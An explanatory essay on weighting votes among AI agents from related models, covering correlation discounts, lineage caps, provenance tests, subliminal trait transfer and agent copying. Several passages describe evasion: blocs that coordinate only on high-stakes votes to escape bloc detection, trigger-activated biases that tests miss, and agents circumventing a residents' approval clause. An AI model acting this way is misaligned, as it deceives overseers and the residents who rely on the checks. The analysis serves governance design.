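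Suppose tests show a correlation of 0.9 between A and D and 0.4 between every other pair, which is close to the average Kohli found between developers. A and D each get a weight of 1/2.7, or 0.37, while B and C each get 1/2.2, or 0.45. C's share of the total rises from 10% to 28%, but it needs more than a third to block. C falls short because its votes also correlate with the others', so its own weight is discounted too. Without that correlation, its share would be 41%.

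The rules give different results if A, B and D vote to drop the approval clause and only C objects:

| Rule | Support | Support needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 90 votes | 67 | Passes |
| Ninety votes | 90 votes | 90 | Passes |
| Unanimity | 90 votes | 100 | Fails |
| At most 25 votes per developer | 30 of 40 | 27 | Passes |
| At most 25 votes per lineage | 25 of 35 | 24 | Passes |
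| Two thirds, plus a majority in each developer's group | 90 votes | 67, and six of the ten on C | Fails |
| Discount for correlation | 72% of the weight | 66.7% | Passes |

Only unanimity and separate consent save the clause here. Separate consent is better, because one faulty agent on A can't block everything. But both leave the residents dependent on C, and if C also prefers to spend without asking, no rule in the table saves the clause.

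### Why test results may not predict the real ballot

A correlation discount relies on test votes resembling real ones. Correlations measured on questions with right answers, like Kohli's, may not hold for a vote on an amendment that depends on preferences. Agents that disagree under test prompts might also all agree under the prompts they share at work, much as the note about duty swayed all eight of Rehm's models.

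Agents or their developers may also have a reason to look independent. If disagreement earns a model more weight, a developer could train it to dissent on harmless questions while still voting with the others on the approval clause. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose a constitution for economies of AI agents that includes automatic checks for voting blocs. They concede that a bloc that coordinates only on high-stakes votes might escape detection indefinitely. They also consider a model provider that trains its model to give biased answers only when a chosen trigger appears. Tests without the trigger would not reveal the bias.

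Records of real votes would be better evidence than tests, but a vote to drop the approval clause might happen only once. By the time the federation could measure the correlation on that subject, the clause would be gone. Ethereum also applies its correlation penalties after the event, but it at least bases them on what validators did.

### Finding out which models are related

Rules based on lineage need a way to detect that D descends from A, in case developer 3 doesn't disclose it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only the two models' outputs. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) usually changes a model only slightly, so the test sends many random prompts to both models and checks whether their outputs match more often than those of unrelated models do. It can't use a fixed cut-off such as 20% agreement, because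 heavier fine-tuning leaves less similarity and unrelated models sometimes match by chance.

A second method, from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), uses the order of the original model's training examples. Language models tend to retain recent examples better than earlier ones. If a suspect model's behaviour follows the same pattern, it probably derives from the original. Because developers shuffle their training examples, an unrelated model should show no such pattern. The federation would need developer 1 to provide a record of the training order. The federation could also require each developer to make its model memorise a secret random string before admission, and later check whether another model has memorised it. This works well but requires altering the original model.

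Distillation is harder to detect than fine-tuning. If developer 3 started from its own base model and trained it on text written by A, D might never have seen A's training examples or secret string. Comparing outputs could still reveal a resemblance, but that method relies on the new model being a lightly changed version of the old one. Developer 3 might not know about the distillation if it bought training data from a supplier that used A.

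A positive result is therefore much more informative than a negative one. Even a perfect ancestry test would miss models that became similar without a common ancestor, as some models from different developers seem to have done in Kohli's panel.

Developer 1 might gain from proving that D descends from A, because the cap of 25 votes would then let the lineage of A and D pass amendments alone. The federation should fix that flaw in the cap before it pays anyone to investigate ancestry.

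### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developer 3 might try to make D independent by removing everything about money, residents and charters from A's outputs before training on them. A 2025 result from Cloud and colleagues suggests this might not be enough. They told a teacher model to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while continuing sequences of numbers, and trained a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, although the data never mentioned them. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found it when the teacher and student shared a base model.

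*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and that researchers also found it in smaller Qwen and Gemma models. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that's right, a developer that retrained all the weights might avoid the effect. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether the explanation holds for the GPT models.

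*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student trained on number sequences often became more inclined towards traits related to the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's trait alone can miss. If A tends to spend without asking, D might pick up a related attitude, such as impatience with audits, and still pass a test about the approval clause. The study measured how much more probable certain answers became compared with the untrained student, and a small rise may not change a vote.

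This evidence is about favourite animals and colours, so it doesn't show that a preference about residents' money would pass from A to D in the same way. But it gives the federation good reason to treat D as related to A even if developer 3 filtered the training data. If the data wasn't filtered, D could learn A's preferences from what A wrote, so the dispute about LoRA hardly matters.

### Voters that anyone can copy

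Counting agents also fails because agents are easy to copy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that many moral intuitions and practices rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for minds in software. One person, one vote assumes that no party can manufacture adult citizens before an election. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* notes that digital minds could greatly outnumber people because they take far less time to create.

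At a threshold of 90%, developer 1 falls five votes short in the federation. With 50 more copies of A, it would have 135 of 150 votes and could pass amendments alone. Under the cap of 25 votes, developer 1 gains nothing from copying, but developer 3 does. Twenty more agents on D would bring developer 3 to the cap and raise the capped total to 60. Developers 1 and 3 could then pass an amendment with 50 votes, and C's ten votes would no longer help either side.

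A deposit makes copying more expensive. In AgentCity, each agent locks up 1,000 units when it registers and gets them back when it leaves. At the prototype's values that is about $2.50, so 50 copies would need $125. Ruan and Zhang say these values give no meaningful deterrence and suggest a deposit of 10% of a project's value in real use. For a project worth $100,000, 50 copies would tie up $500,000. That would deter some attackers, but it favours whichever developer has the most money.

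Another solution is to give all copies of a model one vote to share. In the federation, A, B, C and D would then have one vote each. Three of the four votes would be more than two thirds, so A, B and D could still pass amendments without C. Developer 1 would also have a reason to release slightly altered versions of A as new models to gain votes. Provenance tests should be good at catching these, because light fine-tuning leaves most of a model unchanged.

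*Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion, asks what would become of democracy if human minds could run as software and multiply. One reader argued that giving every copy a vote would severely restrict copying, and that the alternative was a huge majority of copies without votes. Denying copies a vote would be a serious matter if they had a moral claim to one. The federation can accept copies without votes more easily if its agents vote as part of a job rather than by right.

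### What company law does about allied shareholders

Company law has long had rules for voters who are formally separate but act together. Under Britain's Takeover Code, shareholders are "acting in concert" if they cooperate, by formal agreement or informal understanding, to gain control of a company. The Code counts their holdings as one. If a purchase takes the combined holding to 30% of the voting rights, the group must normally offer to buy out the other shareholders.

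Applied literally, this test would miss the federation's problem, because agents on A and agents on D can vote the same way without any understanding between them. The Code's presumptions are more useful. For example, it presumes that companies in the same corporate group act in concert unless there is evidence to the contrary. The federation's charter could likewise presume that two models belong together if they share a developer, a base model or a teacher, and leave it to the developer to show otherwise. Developer 1 would then gain nothing by moving B to a subsidiary. It makes sense for the developer to carry the burden of proof because provenance tests can't prove independence.

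When a shareholder reaches 30%, no one loses votes, but the remaining shareholders can sell their shares at a fair price. The charter could similarly require the residents' approval for any amendment while one lineage held more than 30% of the votes. The federation would then not need to decide how much to discount A's votes, and a developer would lose power by growing past the limit.

### What published charters require

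AgentCity has a detailed constitution, but its registration record has no field for an agent's model or developer. The record lists an identity, a responsible human owner, an agent type and a reputation score. Each agent has one vote, and a decision is valid if at least 60% of agents take part. Agents rank the proposals, and the one that wins the most head-to-head comparisons passes. If the federation used these rules, A's 70 agents would meet the participation requirement and decide every comparison by themselves.

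Ruan and Zhang recommend using models from several providers, so that one compromised provider can't affect every agent. They offer this as a safeguard for the system, not a condition for voting. They also acknowledge that no major provider offers cryptographic proof of which weights an agent is running, so a field listing an agent's model would depend on what its owner reports.

The constitution's closest thing to an independence requirement is its check for blocs. Software compares the agents' rankings, flags pairs that are too similar, and delays a proposal if a flagged bloc holds a critical share of the vote. A panel of human adjudicators can then step in. The check is meant to find collusion, but honest copies of A would probably trigger it too. In the federation, this could delay nearly every proposal, because A's 70 agents always hold a critical share.

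It is not known whether the check works, because AgentCity's experiments had produced no results when Ruan and Zhang described it. In the planned test, five agents submit identical rankings, which Ruan and Zhang call the easiest case to detect. A further analysis would vary how closely the agents coordinate.

Other published experiments also give no weight to a voter's origin. The ballots that Niranjani and colleagues used record a vote and a short reason, and *Project Sid* asked each citizen only to vote yes, no or abstain. In each of the 40 sessions in *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), six or seven agents running on a single model drafted and voted on a constitution. The researchers kept the number of sessions small enough to read every constitution. Those drafts would be a good place to check whether copies of one model ever propose a limit on their own bloc.

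Advice is easier to find than binding rules. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a range of models and prompts wherever agents decide by consensus. It also recommends hiding other agents' answers from each agent until it has given its own. Hiding them would stop agents from following the first speaker, but 70 copies of A could still reach the same answer separately. He and Yu's prototype does cap each model family, but only among reviewers of infrastructure changes.

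*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) proposes a different cap for organisations that members govern by votes on a blockchain. It would limit AI agents' combined share of voting power, whatever models they run on. According to the paper, no current organisation of this kind enforces such a limit. With a cap of 25%, AI agents alone could not reach two thirds of the total voting power, however similar they were.

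However, the cap would have to apply to votes cast. *Toward Web 4.0* cites an average participation rate of 6.3% in these organisations. If AI agents held a quarter of the voting power and always voted, while people voted at that rate, the agents would cast 84% of the votes.

AgentCity's strongest protection is that only people can change the foundational contracts, which set the system's purpose and limits. Its agents can make rules about tasks, budgets and deadlines. If the federation put the approval clause in the foundational contracts, A's 70 votes could not remove it. The residents would then depend on the people who control those contracts, and on agents not finding a way around the clause through ordinary budget decisions.

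### The price of independence

Separate consent protects the approval clause by making all amendments harder to pass, including good ones. Suppose each developer's group independently approves a useful amendment 80% of the time. All the groups would approve it 51% of the time if there were three of them, but only 11% of the time if there were ten, so an electorate with more independent groups would deadlock more often. Requiring separate consent for only a few clauses would limit this problem.

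Small developers gain bargaining power as well. Developer 3 supplies only 5% of the agents, but it could instruct them to refuse every amendment until the federation bought more copies of D. Buchanan and Tullock described this holdout problem in voting rules close to unanimity. Requiring a minimum size for groups with a veto would help, but a minimum of ten agents would also give developer 3 a reason to add five copies.

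When votes depend on models being distinct, developers also benefit from making related models look unrelated. They can do this with subsidiaries, new names and light retraining. The federation then has to pay for investigations that may find nothing. Sham diversity could leave the federation worse off than an openly uniform electorate, because residents who think they have three independent checks may stop looking for another.

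In seeking new lineages, the federation could also lower its standard for admission. Suppose that, under its cap of 25 votes per developer, it admits ten agents on model E, which comes from a fourth developer and approves almost anything. The capped total rises to 50, and an amendment needs 34 votes to pass. Developer 1 and D have only 30 votes, so they can no longer pass one by themselves. Developer 1 and E have 35, so adding E makes the electorate more varied but also gives developer 1 a more reliable ally.

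Under separate consent, E would do less harm because it could add a veto but not remove C's. An attacker could still use an easily manipulated model to block repairs to the charter. The federation should therefore test a model's judgment on harmful amendments before giving it credit for being different, and few models may pass. If there are too few independent lineages, the charter must be protected by something outside the electorate.
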